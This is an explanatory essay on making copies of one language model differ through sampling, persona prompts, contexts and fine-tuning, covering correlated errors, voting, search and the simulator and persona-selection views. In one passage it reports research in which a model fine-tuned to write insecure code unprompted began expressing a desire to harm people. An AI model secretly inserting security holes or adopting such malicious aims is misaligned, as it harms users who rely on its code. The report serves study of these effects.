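# Making copies of one AI model differ through prompts, sampling, context and fine-tuning

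## What a copy is and what can make copies differ

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can load them onto many machines and run many instances of the model at once. Each running instance is a copy. Copies start out identical, but their operators can make them differ by giving each one its own instructions, random draws, text to read or extra training.

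Suppose a laboratory sets a hundred copies of one model to look for a better solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries charge between the electrodes. A hundred human chemists would have different educations, which would lead them to explore different materials. The copies might spread out in much the same way, in which case the laboratory has something like a hundred researchers. Or they might all propose the same family of compounds in different words, in which case the laboratory is paying for the electricity to run a hundred copies and getting the work of one researcher.

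Forecasts of AI progress often count copies as workers, so it matters how much the copies differ. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI development, defines its milestones by systems that match the best human coders or researchers and are cheap enough to run in large numbers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the work of Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought Research, on a world in which AI companies run thousands or millions of copies of such systems. Davidson estimates that the number of top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations is in the double digits. In 2024 interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five AI researchers were asked to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which on paper equals 900 workers per employee.

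The trouble with this arithmetic is that research doesn't add up the way factory output does. As Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out, a firm that doubles its labour and machines can always make the same goods twice, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have discovered one algorithm. More researchers help only as far as the work splits into different useful tasks. Trammell thinks AI copies are badly placed here at present, because their biases are highly correlated: even if every copy were Einstein's equal, a hundred Einsteins might have been slower with quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. (Trammell doesn't expect this to last. Neural networks are easier to reshape than brains, and enough investment in further training should eventually make AI teams more varied than human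 ones.)

A similar dispute took place in the comments on *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post about a paper that assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power. A commenter objected that human researchers each bring new ideas and backgrounds, while every AI is an identical clone. The post's author replied with a thought experiment about a machine that duplicates a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies would bring no new ideas at first, but engineers retrain and come up with new ideas all the time, so the copies could too. Hiring other people instead would draw from a limited pool of talent, and the later hires would be worse than Ava. The commenter accepted this argument for a couple of Avas, but not for a whole company of them, because that would entrench all her blind spots.

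The author's reply depends on the Avas growing apart once they start working on different things. That seems a safe assumption for people, but it is most of what is in dispute for copies of a language model. In ordinary use, a copy's weights don't change while it works, and only the text in its context does.

### How a model draws its next word

A copy's context is the text it reads: its instructions, the question, any documents and tool results, and whatever it has already written. From the context, the model computes a raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. Because each drawn token feeds into the next step, one different word early on can change the rest of an answer.

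Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give the formula:

$$\Pr(v_k) = \frac{e^{l_k/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/\tau}}$$

Here $v_k$ is a candidate token, $l_k$ is its raw score and $\tau$ is the temperature. Say a copy has written "The first thing to try is a larger", and only three words can follow: "model" with a score of 2, "dataset" with 1 and "batch" with 0. At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "model" gets 7.39/11.11, or about two thirds. Other temperatures give other splits:

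| Next word | Score | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| dataset | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| batch | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the most probable word every time. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the words, so "model" stays the most probable at every setting. Temperature strengthens or weakens preferences that the weights and the context have already set, but cannot add new ones.

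Operators can also adjust two related settings, top-k, which restricts the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p, which cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens. They can also set the sampling seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a separate seed with each request, so that repeating a request with the same seed gives the same text even above temperature 0. An operator can therefore get a hundred different texts from a hundred copies by giving each copy its own seed.

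Copies of a model often produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature 0, where chance should play no part. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 distinct texts. A server processes many requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different result, which can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then, on Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. Queens is a borough of New York City, so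 the first difference was small in meaning, and the count of 80 distinct texts may overstate how much the answers differed.

Customers of some newer models can't change these settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value that a customer sends. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still mention non-default values for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message that appears for any temperature other than the default of 1. These customers can still sample as many times as they like, but always from the distribution the company chose.

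### What each measure changes

All of this fits in one line. A copy's answer $y$ is a draw from a distribution that depends on the weights $\theta$, the context $x$ and the temperature $\tau$:

$$y \sim p_{\theta,\tau}(\,\cdot \mid x)$$

Operators can make copies differ in five ways. Sampling settings, including the seed, affect only how outputs are drawn. Persona prompts and differing contexts change the model's input, and fine-tuning and training seeds change its weights.

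Changing the sampling settings or seed doesn't change $\theta$ or $x$, so the copies draw from the same distribution, or from versions of it at different temperatures. Repeated draws can still turn up an unusual approach. If a model takes that approach in one answer out of a hundred, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies takes it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. If it does so in one answer out of a hundred thousand, the chance is about 0.1%, and the laboratory will most likely never see it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, liken this kind of variation to local search: a copy at a high temperature may escape a common misconception by happening to draw a less probable word.

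A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as some described person or expert. It changes $x$, so the same weights produce a different distribution. Singer and Garzino Demo expect this to have a large effect. They argue that a copy told to treat a social crisis as a neoclassical economist would will attend to incentives and markets, while a copy told to be a political theorist will attend to power and precedent. But they dismiss having a model play devil's advocate against itself, on the grounds that the critic draws on the same distribution that produced the mistake. If the training data lacked some chemical interaction, the critic will generally lack it too.

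These two positions are in tension. If a gap remains when a model is told to be a critic, it presumably also remains when the model is told to be a political theorist. The most natural way to reconcile them is to say that a persona changes which parts of its knowledge a model uses, but not what it knows. That could still be valuable, particularly if one set of weights really contains many different thinkers.

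Differing contexts also change $x$, and they can add information that the weights don't contain, such as a paper published after training ended, the result of an experiment, or a long record of failed attempts. A copy whose context includes a test in which a compound cracked may judge that compound differently from a copy without that result. Trammell observes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new instances can begin with identical weights and contexts and can share code and experiment logs without years of onboarding. But sharing logs also makes the copies' contexts more alike, which reduces this source of difference.

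Fine-tuning and training seeds change $\theta$ itself. Companies first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoner that works through a problem before answering. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data or rewards. An operator can fine-tune copies separately, for example one batch on electrochemistry papers and another on polymer physics. The training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the data. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a new seed produces somewhat different weights, in ways nobody chose. (Changing the seed for the whole of training really produces a new model, which stretches the word "copy".) These methods cost far more than changing a prompt, but the copies they produce still differ when they read exactly the same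 text.

### Telling a new approach from a new wording

The resulting differences between copies may not be useful. Surface variation changes the wording, tone or stated identity but leaves the idea, the method and the likely errors the same. Variation of approach changes the ideas tried, the methods used or the errors made. Researchers have three ways of telling the two kinds apart, and the results don't always agree.

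Researchers usually check whether ideas differ by measuring embedding similarity. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores how close two lists are. For *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), researchers gave 12 leading models from four companies two tasks based on scientific papers and collected ten answers per model for each. On papers from AI4Mat, a workshop on AI for materials, the average similarity was 0.72 between answers from a single model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. On papers from the journal PLOS Biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Even switching to another company's model, with entirely different weights, added only a little variety, which is a reason not to expect much from a light fine-tune.

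Embedding scores are only a rough measure of how much ideas differ, though. Two hypotheses that make opposite predictions about one electrolyte share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so they may well score as similar. Style also affects the scores. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied people writing metaphors with AI help and found that working in their native language made the pool of ideas more varied. When the analysis also included the explanations, which AI had polished into more uniform prose, this advantage was no longer statistically significant, even though the ideas were as varied as before.

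Researchers can also check whether copies make different errors. If two copies each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 15%, their errors are correlated, and one copy is a poor check on the other. Researchers can't see this from average accuracy. Renze and Guven gave GPT-3.5 ten exams at different temperatures. On two of them, one in legal reasoning and one in mathematics, changing the temperature significantly changed how often the model got individual problems right, but its average over all the problems stayed about the same.

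The most demanding test is whether the varied group achieves more than the same number of copies of the same model would with the same budget and no attempt to make them differ. Trammell suggests a similar experiment, in which larger and larger populations of AI agents work on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. If the experiment were run with and without personas, or with and without separate reading for each agent, the difference in results at each population size would show how much that measure helps on that problem.

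A simple problem shows that the three tests can give different results. A straight 100-metre fence with a post every 10 metres, including one at each end, needs 11 posts. One copy divides 100 by 10 and answers 10. Another lists the posts at 10 metres, 20 metres and so on up to 100, and also answers 10. The methods differ, so the pair passes the test of ideas. Both copies left out the post at the start, so the pair fails the test of errors, and anyone who checks one answer against the other becomes more confident in a wrong number.

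Suppose three copies all divide and then add one, but one makes a mistake in the addition and answers 12. The copies use the same method but differ in their errors, and a majority vote returns 11. Three samples from a single plain prompt could do the same, since random mistakes needn't fall in the same place. So if the operator had told the copies to act as a surveyor, a farmer and a mathematician, the correct vote would not be evidence that the personas helped.

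## What a group gains when its members think alike

The laboratory in the battery example could pool the judgments of its hundred copies by asking all of them whether a certain compound will crack and going with the majority. It could also use the copies to search, by asking each one for a compound and then making and testing every suggestion. A pooled answer is wrong whenever most of the copies are wrong, but a search needs only one copy to be right, as long as the test picks out the good compound. This difference can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

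### Pooling judgments

Suppose $n$ copies each estimate a number, such as a compound's conductivity. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the summed errors is $n$ variances plus $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each (every pair counts twice). Averaging divides the sum by $n$, which divides its variance by $n^2$:

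$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of $m$ independent copies would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of copies, meaning how many independent copies would do as well as this group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

However large the group gets, this number never exceeds $1/r$.

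| Correlation r | 100 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the laboratory could run ten times as many copies and gain almost nothing. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would make its existing hundred copies worth more than four times as much. High correlations do occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

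Copies with separate seeds make correlated errors even though their random draws are independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain this formally by treating the copies as scattering independently around a shared centre. If the model tends to overestimate the conductivity of sulphides, every copy's estimate for a sulphide scatters around the same inflated value. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves the inflation. Across many questions, these shared errors show up as correlation. On order-of-magnitude estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute about 87% of the squared error to them. New seeds can't reduce that part of the error, so an operator would have to give different copies different centres.

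Condorcet's jury theorem covers yes-or-no questions and voters who err independently. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof.

Copies of one model violate the independence condition. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on 80% of the questions. On the other 20%, the model has a misconception, so each copy is right only 30% of the time, and the copies that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer. One copy scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The table compares votes among these copies with votes among hypothetical copies that also score 78% but err independently.

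| Copies voting | With the shared misconception | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 92.6% |
| 21 | 80.5% | 99.8% |
| Very many | 80.0% | 100% |

The vote among the real copies is most accurate with five copies and gets worse as more are added. With five, it is right on 99% of the ordinary questions, so extra copies mostly make it wrong more often on the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, in general, a growing vote among samples from one model settles on the answer the model gives most often to each question.

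Variety has to be fairly strong to change this. Suppose personas raised the copies' chance of being right on the misconception questions from 30% to 45%. A single copy's overall accuracy would rise to 81%, but a very large vote would stay at 80%, because most copies would still choose the misconception every time. If the personas raised the chance to 55%, the large vote would reach 100%, even though the copies' errors would still be correlated at about 0.14. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that shared causes of error set a minimum on a vote's error rate only if they can push the group below even odds.

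For the same reason, the effective number of copies is a poor predictor of how accurate a majority vote will be. In the original example, the correlation between two copies' results is 0.34, so by this measure even a very large group is worth only about three independent copies. But three independent copies would score 87.6%, while the very large group scores 80%. The score also depends on the pattern of shared failure. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a model in which the copies are all right or all wrong together with probability $r$ and err independently the rest of the time. With the same 78% accuracy and 0.34 correlation, a very large group would then score about 93%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), on AI trading signals, makes the general point for three voters that the majority's accuracy depends on how often all three are right together, which the correlations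 between pairs don't determine.

### Searching with a reliable check

When a test can recognise a good answer, copies that get it wrong cost money but do no other harm. If each of $n$ copies independently tries the right approach with probability $p$, at least one does with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is the 63% from earlier when $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 100. Suppose ten of the copies get prompts that raise their chance to 20%, while the other ninety stay at 1%. The chance that no copy tries the right approach falls to $0.8^{10} \times 0.99^{90}$, about 4%, so the group succeeds 96% of the time. The laboratory would need about 312 copies at 1% to do as well.

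Those ten prompts could be worth using even if they made the copies worse at nearly everything else. A persona that leads a copy to make nine silly suggestions and one that no other copy would have made is unhelpful when the copies vote on an answer but useful when they search for one. A study that measures only average accuracy may therefore reject the prompts that would help a search.

If no prompt raises the chance of success above zero, more copies don't help, at least while they work separately. A model with an average success rate of 1% may also have no chance on many of the problems. If every copy has a 1% chance on each of a hundred problems, a hundred copies will solve about 63 of them. If the model always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, its average is also 1%, but a hundred copies will solve only one. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula for searching, as the group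 grows, its success rate rises towards the share of problems that a single copy has any chance of solving.

The check has to be accurate, especially when right answers are rare. Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the check passes right answers divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Suppose one suggested compound in a hundred works, and a quick test passes 90% of working compounds and 1% of useless ones. The ratio is 90, so the odds go from 1:99 to 90:99, and a compound that passes still has only a 48% chance of working. Passing a second test with the same error rates would raise this to 99%, if the two tests' mistakes are independent.

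Another copy of the model is unlikely to meet that condition, because it probably shares the misconception that produced the useless suggestion. If the laboratory uses a copy as judge, it is pooling again. Searching works much better in mathematics, because a computer proof checker almost never accepts a false proof.

### What a prompt can add to what the weights hold

The arithmetic takes $p$ as given, but it matters a great deal what can change it. There is a general argument that a persona prompt can do only so much. It uses mutual information, written $I(Y;A)$, which measures how much learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $Y$ be the truth about some question, $W$ the model's weights together with the question, $P$ a persona prompt and $A$ the copy's answer. The copy computes $A$ from $W$ and $P$, plus random draws that have nothing to do with $Y$. By a theorem called the data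 processing inequality, computation can't create information about $Y$ that its inputs lack:

$$I(Y;A) \le I(Y;W,P) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;P \mid W)$$

The last term is zero if the persona contains no relevant fact that isn't already in $W$. A copy can learn from a test report that a compound cracked in a test last week, but not from being told that it is an electrochemist with thirty years' experience.

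Other researchers apply the same theorem to conversations. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that a message from one agent to another is computed from the sender's context, so it can't contain more information about the answer than that context did. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) extends this to debates among copies. Without outside input, each round can keep or lose information about the evidence but can't gain any. An input with direct access to the evidence can add some.

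Experiments support part of this. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates among copies had no advantage over votes across nine independent samples at the same budget. Fortuna and Bertalanič did find a gain when copies read each other's answers to grade-school mathematics problems and revised their own. Accuracy rose by about 26 points, whether a copy had one peer or 29, although the copies received no new facts. The original prompt had asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the gain probably came because revising gave the copies their first real chance to reason before answering.

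The argument leaves out the value of computation, though, because mutual information counts everything that an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could work out from the inputs. The number 8,051 contains all the information about its two prime factors, so by this measure the answer "83 and 97" adds nothing, even though most people would find it useful. A model's weights presumably contain many such unstated conclusions, such as one that follows from combining two findings from different fields that together suggest a new electrolyte. A persona could get a copy to combine them without adding any evidence. The inequality limits what the copies can achieve, but it does not establish how close a plain prompt gets to that limit.

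It also applies to the weights as a whole, not to any one answer, so a hundred answers can reveal more than one. In the voting example, about 90 of 100 copies agree on an ordinary question, but only about 70 agree on a question where the model has a misconception. A majority vote discards this difference. A laboratory that noticed the difference could focus its experiments on the questions where the copies disagree most.

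The condition that the persona contains no relevant fact is easy to break by accident. A chemist may tell ten copies to answer as specialists in sulphides because sulphides look promising, and the prompt then passes on some of the chemist's knowledge. If an operator tries fifty personas and keeps the ones that scored best, the choice of personas carries information from the scores. *PACE* (2026) lists two further conditions for comparing one agent with several: the total reasoning budget must be the same, and the single agent must not get worse as its context grows longer. The second condition often fails, and splitting a long job between copies can then help even if they are identical. Giving the copies separate tools or letting them run code can also help, because it brings in new results.

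### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

The best-known mathematical case for variety comes from economics. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) describes each problem solver by a perspective, which is a way of representing the possible solutions, and a heuristic, which is a rule for choosing which solutions to look at next. A solver moves to better solutions until its heuristic finds no improvement, and then it is stuck. When the members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, the group gets stuck only at a solution that none of them can improve.

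An example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how this works. There are four designs, and each solver always makes the same move from a given design:

| Current design | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a (stuck) |
| b | 0.50 | b (stuck) | c |
| c | 0.75 | d | c (stuck) |
| d | 1.00 | d | d |

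Solver 1 is better on average, but from design a it gets only as far as b, and so would a hundred copies of it. With Solver 2's help, the pair goes from a to b to c to d. Neither solver can reach d from a alone, so running them separately would fail no matter how many copies were used. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes this gain to combining tools rather than to the higher chance of success from more independent attempts, which $1-(1-p)^n$ describes.

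Hong and Page compared teams of problem solvers on a ring of 2,000 solutions with random values between 0 and 100. Each solver searched the ring using a heuristic, a list of three different jumps of 1 to 12 steps. Over 50 trials, a team of the ten best solvers reached an average of 92.56, and a team of ten random solvers reached 94.53. When jumps could be as long as 20 steps, the random team's lead grew to about two and a half points. The best solvers had similar heuristics, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

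Hong and Page also proved that a random group of solvers can outperform a group of the strongest ones. Their theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best one, each solution except the best has at least one solver that can move on from it, and there is a single strongest solver. Then there are numbers $N_1 < N$ such that $N_1$ solvers drawn at random do better than the $N_1$ strongest out of $N$ drawn at random.

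The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because solvers may move between solutions of equal value, so a group can alternate between two of them forever. To show that the corrected version is trivial, Thompson uses a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Ten thousand rolls will include far more than fifty copies of the strongest solver, so the best fifty are all copies of that solver, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a group of all the solvers with a group of copies of one. It assumes that solvers can be cloned and that clones can't help each other. Thompson points out that ten copies of an algorithm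 would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't.

Thompson also reran the simulation with teams whose heuristics differed as much as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than typical random ones, so Thompson concluded that the benefit came from randomness, not diversity.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) concede part of this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They note that an extra assumption about ties repairs the theorem, and that Page had already added one in a 2007 book. They regard the simulation as the real result, and in their replication the random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. Their answer on randomness is also convincing. Hong and Page's measure compares heuristics position by position, so it rates (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both contain the same three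 jumps. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many different jumps as possible, those teams beat the random ones. So Thompson's teams varied a lot on the surface, but not necessarily much in approach.

But the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. On Hong and Page's ring, the value of one solution is unrelated to the value of its neighbour, so no solver can have a skill that carries over to the next problem. Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape so that nearby solutions had similar values, and past a certain smoothness the team of strongest solvers won by a small margin. With a larger set of possible jumps, the random team won again. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that in nearly half the runs the ten random solvers had all twelve possible jumps between them, so they were winning by trying everything,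 which no team of researchers, human or AI, is going to do. They accept the proof of the theorem but regard the theorem as a weak result about very large groups that doesn't show how to put together a real team.

Hong and Page's model assumes that clones of a solver add nothing, which is its most questionable assumption when applied to copies of a language model. Romaniega observes that, by this rule, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no more use than one, and suggests that real copies would divide up the work or carry on where another had stopped. Language models have a further advantage, because Hong and Page's solvers always stop in the same place from a given starting point, while two copies with the same prompt but different seeds can stop in different places. Hong and Page's model therefore undervalues identical copies, and is not good evidence that they are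 worth no more than one.

Hong and Page's result can't show that personas help. All of their solvers can recognise a better solution when they see one, so the result applies to searching for solutions under that condition and doesn't carry over to voting. Hong and Page also gave their solvers different heuristics by hand. An operator who writes a persona prompt hopes it will give a copy a different heuristic, which it can do only if the model's weights contain more than one way of approaching the problem.

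## The argument that one model can simulate many different thinkers

The main reason to expect a model's weights to contain many ways of approaching a problem is that the model learned from text by many people. The argument goes like this:

1. The training text came from a huge number of authors, who differed in what they knew, what they wanted and how they reasoned.
2. A model can predict this text well only if it learns how different kinds of author would continue it.
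3. A prompt contains clues about who is writing, so changing the prompt changes which authors' continuations the model produces.
4. One set of weights can therefore supply many different perspectives.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the idea as a formula:

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

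Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is what comes next, and $z$ is the author's state, including their beliefs, goals and emotions, which the text doesn't label. The formula averages over what each possible author would write next, giving more weight to authors who are more likely to have written the text so far.

Suppose only two kinds of chemist write "The most promising electrolyte is a". Three quarters are sulphide specialists, who continue with "sulphide" 90% of the time and "polymer" 10% of the time. The rest are polymer specialists, who do the reverse. The probability that the next word is "sulphide" is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the text opens with "As a polymer chemist", and this raises the share of polymer specialists to 95%, the probability falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. This makes "polymer" the most likely next word, which changing the temperature could not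 have done.

Training favours a model that tracks the author. The penalty for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. In the example, a model that gives "sulphide" 70% whoever the author is has an average penalty of 0.61 per word, while a model that distinguishes the two kinds of chemist has an average penalty of 0.33.

But the penalty depends only on the words. A model could learn that polymer chemists write "polymer" without learning anything about how they choose a polymer, and a persona prompt would then produce only surface variation. Shortcuts like this fail on harder text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it has learned how to multiply. So the second premise is more convincing for text that shows an author's reasoning than for text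 that gives only their conclusions, and a lot of scientific writing leaves out the reasoning.

### Characters and the model behind them

The simulator view is that a language model can produce many characters and is not itself any one of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) take this idea from Janus (2022) and apply it to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by giving it the opening of a script to continue, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to improvised theatre, because nothing fixes the character in advance. At any point the text so far fits many characters, and each new line rules some of them out.

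They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Suppose the chatbot has answered that the object is metal, fits in a pocket and costs less than a car. A human player would have picked something at the start, such as a key. The chatbot hasn't picked anything, and only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot may name a key. If the person then regenerates that last reply, it may name a coin, which fits the answers just as well. (Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in hidden notes. Reasoning models do write notes before they answer.)

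Personas work in a similar way. The prompt "You are an electrochemist" fits many people, so two copies given this prompt and different seeds could become different electrochemists, one who trusts computer simulations and one who doesn't. Kang and colleagues say that each run samples a different person from the group the prompt describes, so they don't consider such inconsistencies a fault in the model. An operator who wants a copy to stay the same person has to add each new trait to its context. In principle, a laboratory could get a hundred different chemists by running one persona prompt with a hundred seeds.

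Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to the assistants that people use. According to their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

Some of the evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The code has no obvious connection with harming people, but someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples suggest a malicious character. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training didn't have this effect, presumably because writing the code then suggested only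 obedience.

These results suggest that the weights store traits in bundles, as they occur in people. A change of character can therefore alter a model's attitudes as well as its wording. But the experiments were about values, and a model could have many sets of values and still have only one way of making a technical choice, such as which electrolyte to use.

### Whether a character brings its own abilities

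A model can write in an expert's voice without being able to do what the expert does. *The shape of AGI* (2023), a blog post about how AI's skills will differ from people's, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the median on 20 exams for American high-school students but lost at tic-tac-toe, even when told to play optimally, and didn't recognise that it had lost. The post says such gaps arise because language models are meant to encode the knowledge of all humanity, not to simulate a single human.

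In the comments, one reader expected developers to build AI research teams with varied members, as they would with people. The reply was that this could create "a diversity of styles, but not necessarily of capabilities". Telling a model to pretend to be an expert helps on some benchmarks, but the returns diminish quickly, and GPT-4 couldn't recognise a winning move at tic-tac-toe even when told to play like Terence Tao. The first reader then told GPT-4 to act as a tic-tac-toe expert and gave it a tool for running code. It still failed, although it never used the tool.

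GPT-4 has long been superseded, so its failures at tic-tac-toe don't show what current models can do. But a simulated character still can't do anything the model can't. Shanahan and colleagues write that a simulator has at least the combined capacities of all its characters, and Marks and colleagues agree that a model can portray a character only as well as its own abilities allow.

One answer to this objection is that a plain prompt may leave some of the model's ability unused. Marks and colleagues note that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it isn't always the most probable continuation. A prompt that makes the author likely to be a careful programmer should produce better code. Such prompts probably help less with assistants, since post-training has already brought out much of that ability.

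A better answer is that a group can benefit from different approaches even if no member becomes more capable, as the two solvers did in the earlier example with four designs. A persona could help in the same way if it changes what the copy tries. The tic-tac-toe test can't detect this, because it only checks whether a persona adds a skill the model lacks.

### The pull of the Assistant

Kang and colleagues argue that post-training weakens the link between the prompt and the author, because companies want an assistant to have a consistent voice and to answer the same prompt similarly each time. The personality part of $z$ then hardly depends on $c$, although other parts, such as the author's goals, still do. A persona prompt would then make the Assistant play a role while its own personality stayed largely the same. Their comparisons of base models with the assistants made from them support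 this for everyday conversation.

The Assistant's preferences can affect even the text a model writes as another character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. If the Assistant's preferences affect personas in the same way, a hundred different characters might all favor the same kinds of hypotheses as the Assistant.

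But post-training does not seem to erase the other characters. Marks and colleagues describe research that found an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When researchers pushed the activity toward the other end, the models responded as if they were not AI assistants. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant's end, so text alone can have some of this effect. The same axis exists in base models, which suggests that post-training moved the default character to one end of a range that was already there.

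Assistants also still behave much like base models when their input isn't formatted as a chat. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, and it continued with the closing lines of a computer notebook file, as if the request had been text inside one. So the model can still do more than play the Assistant, but it is less clear how much of that range a persona prompt can bring out in an ordinary chat. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they expect that a lot more post-training could make models less like their base models.

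Operators with access to a base model can also use the tandem models that Kang and colleagues propose, in which the base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant picks one without rewriting it. This gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments, which tested how well models imitate human speakers. A laboratory could try the same with hypotheses, using the base model for variety and the assistant to reject nonsense, though finding an electrolyte is a very different task from imitating how people talk.

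### Stereotypes and shared gaps

Persona prompts are usually a sentence or two long. Kang and colleagues argue that any short list of traits leaves out most of what makes someone an individual, and that assistants given such prompts fall back on stereotypes. Experiments on simulated populations have also measured this narrowing. Many polymer chemists fit the prompt "you are a polymer chemist", but a hundred copies may all simulate the same textbook one. The laboratory would then get much less variety from its seeds than the twenty-questions analogy suggests.

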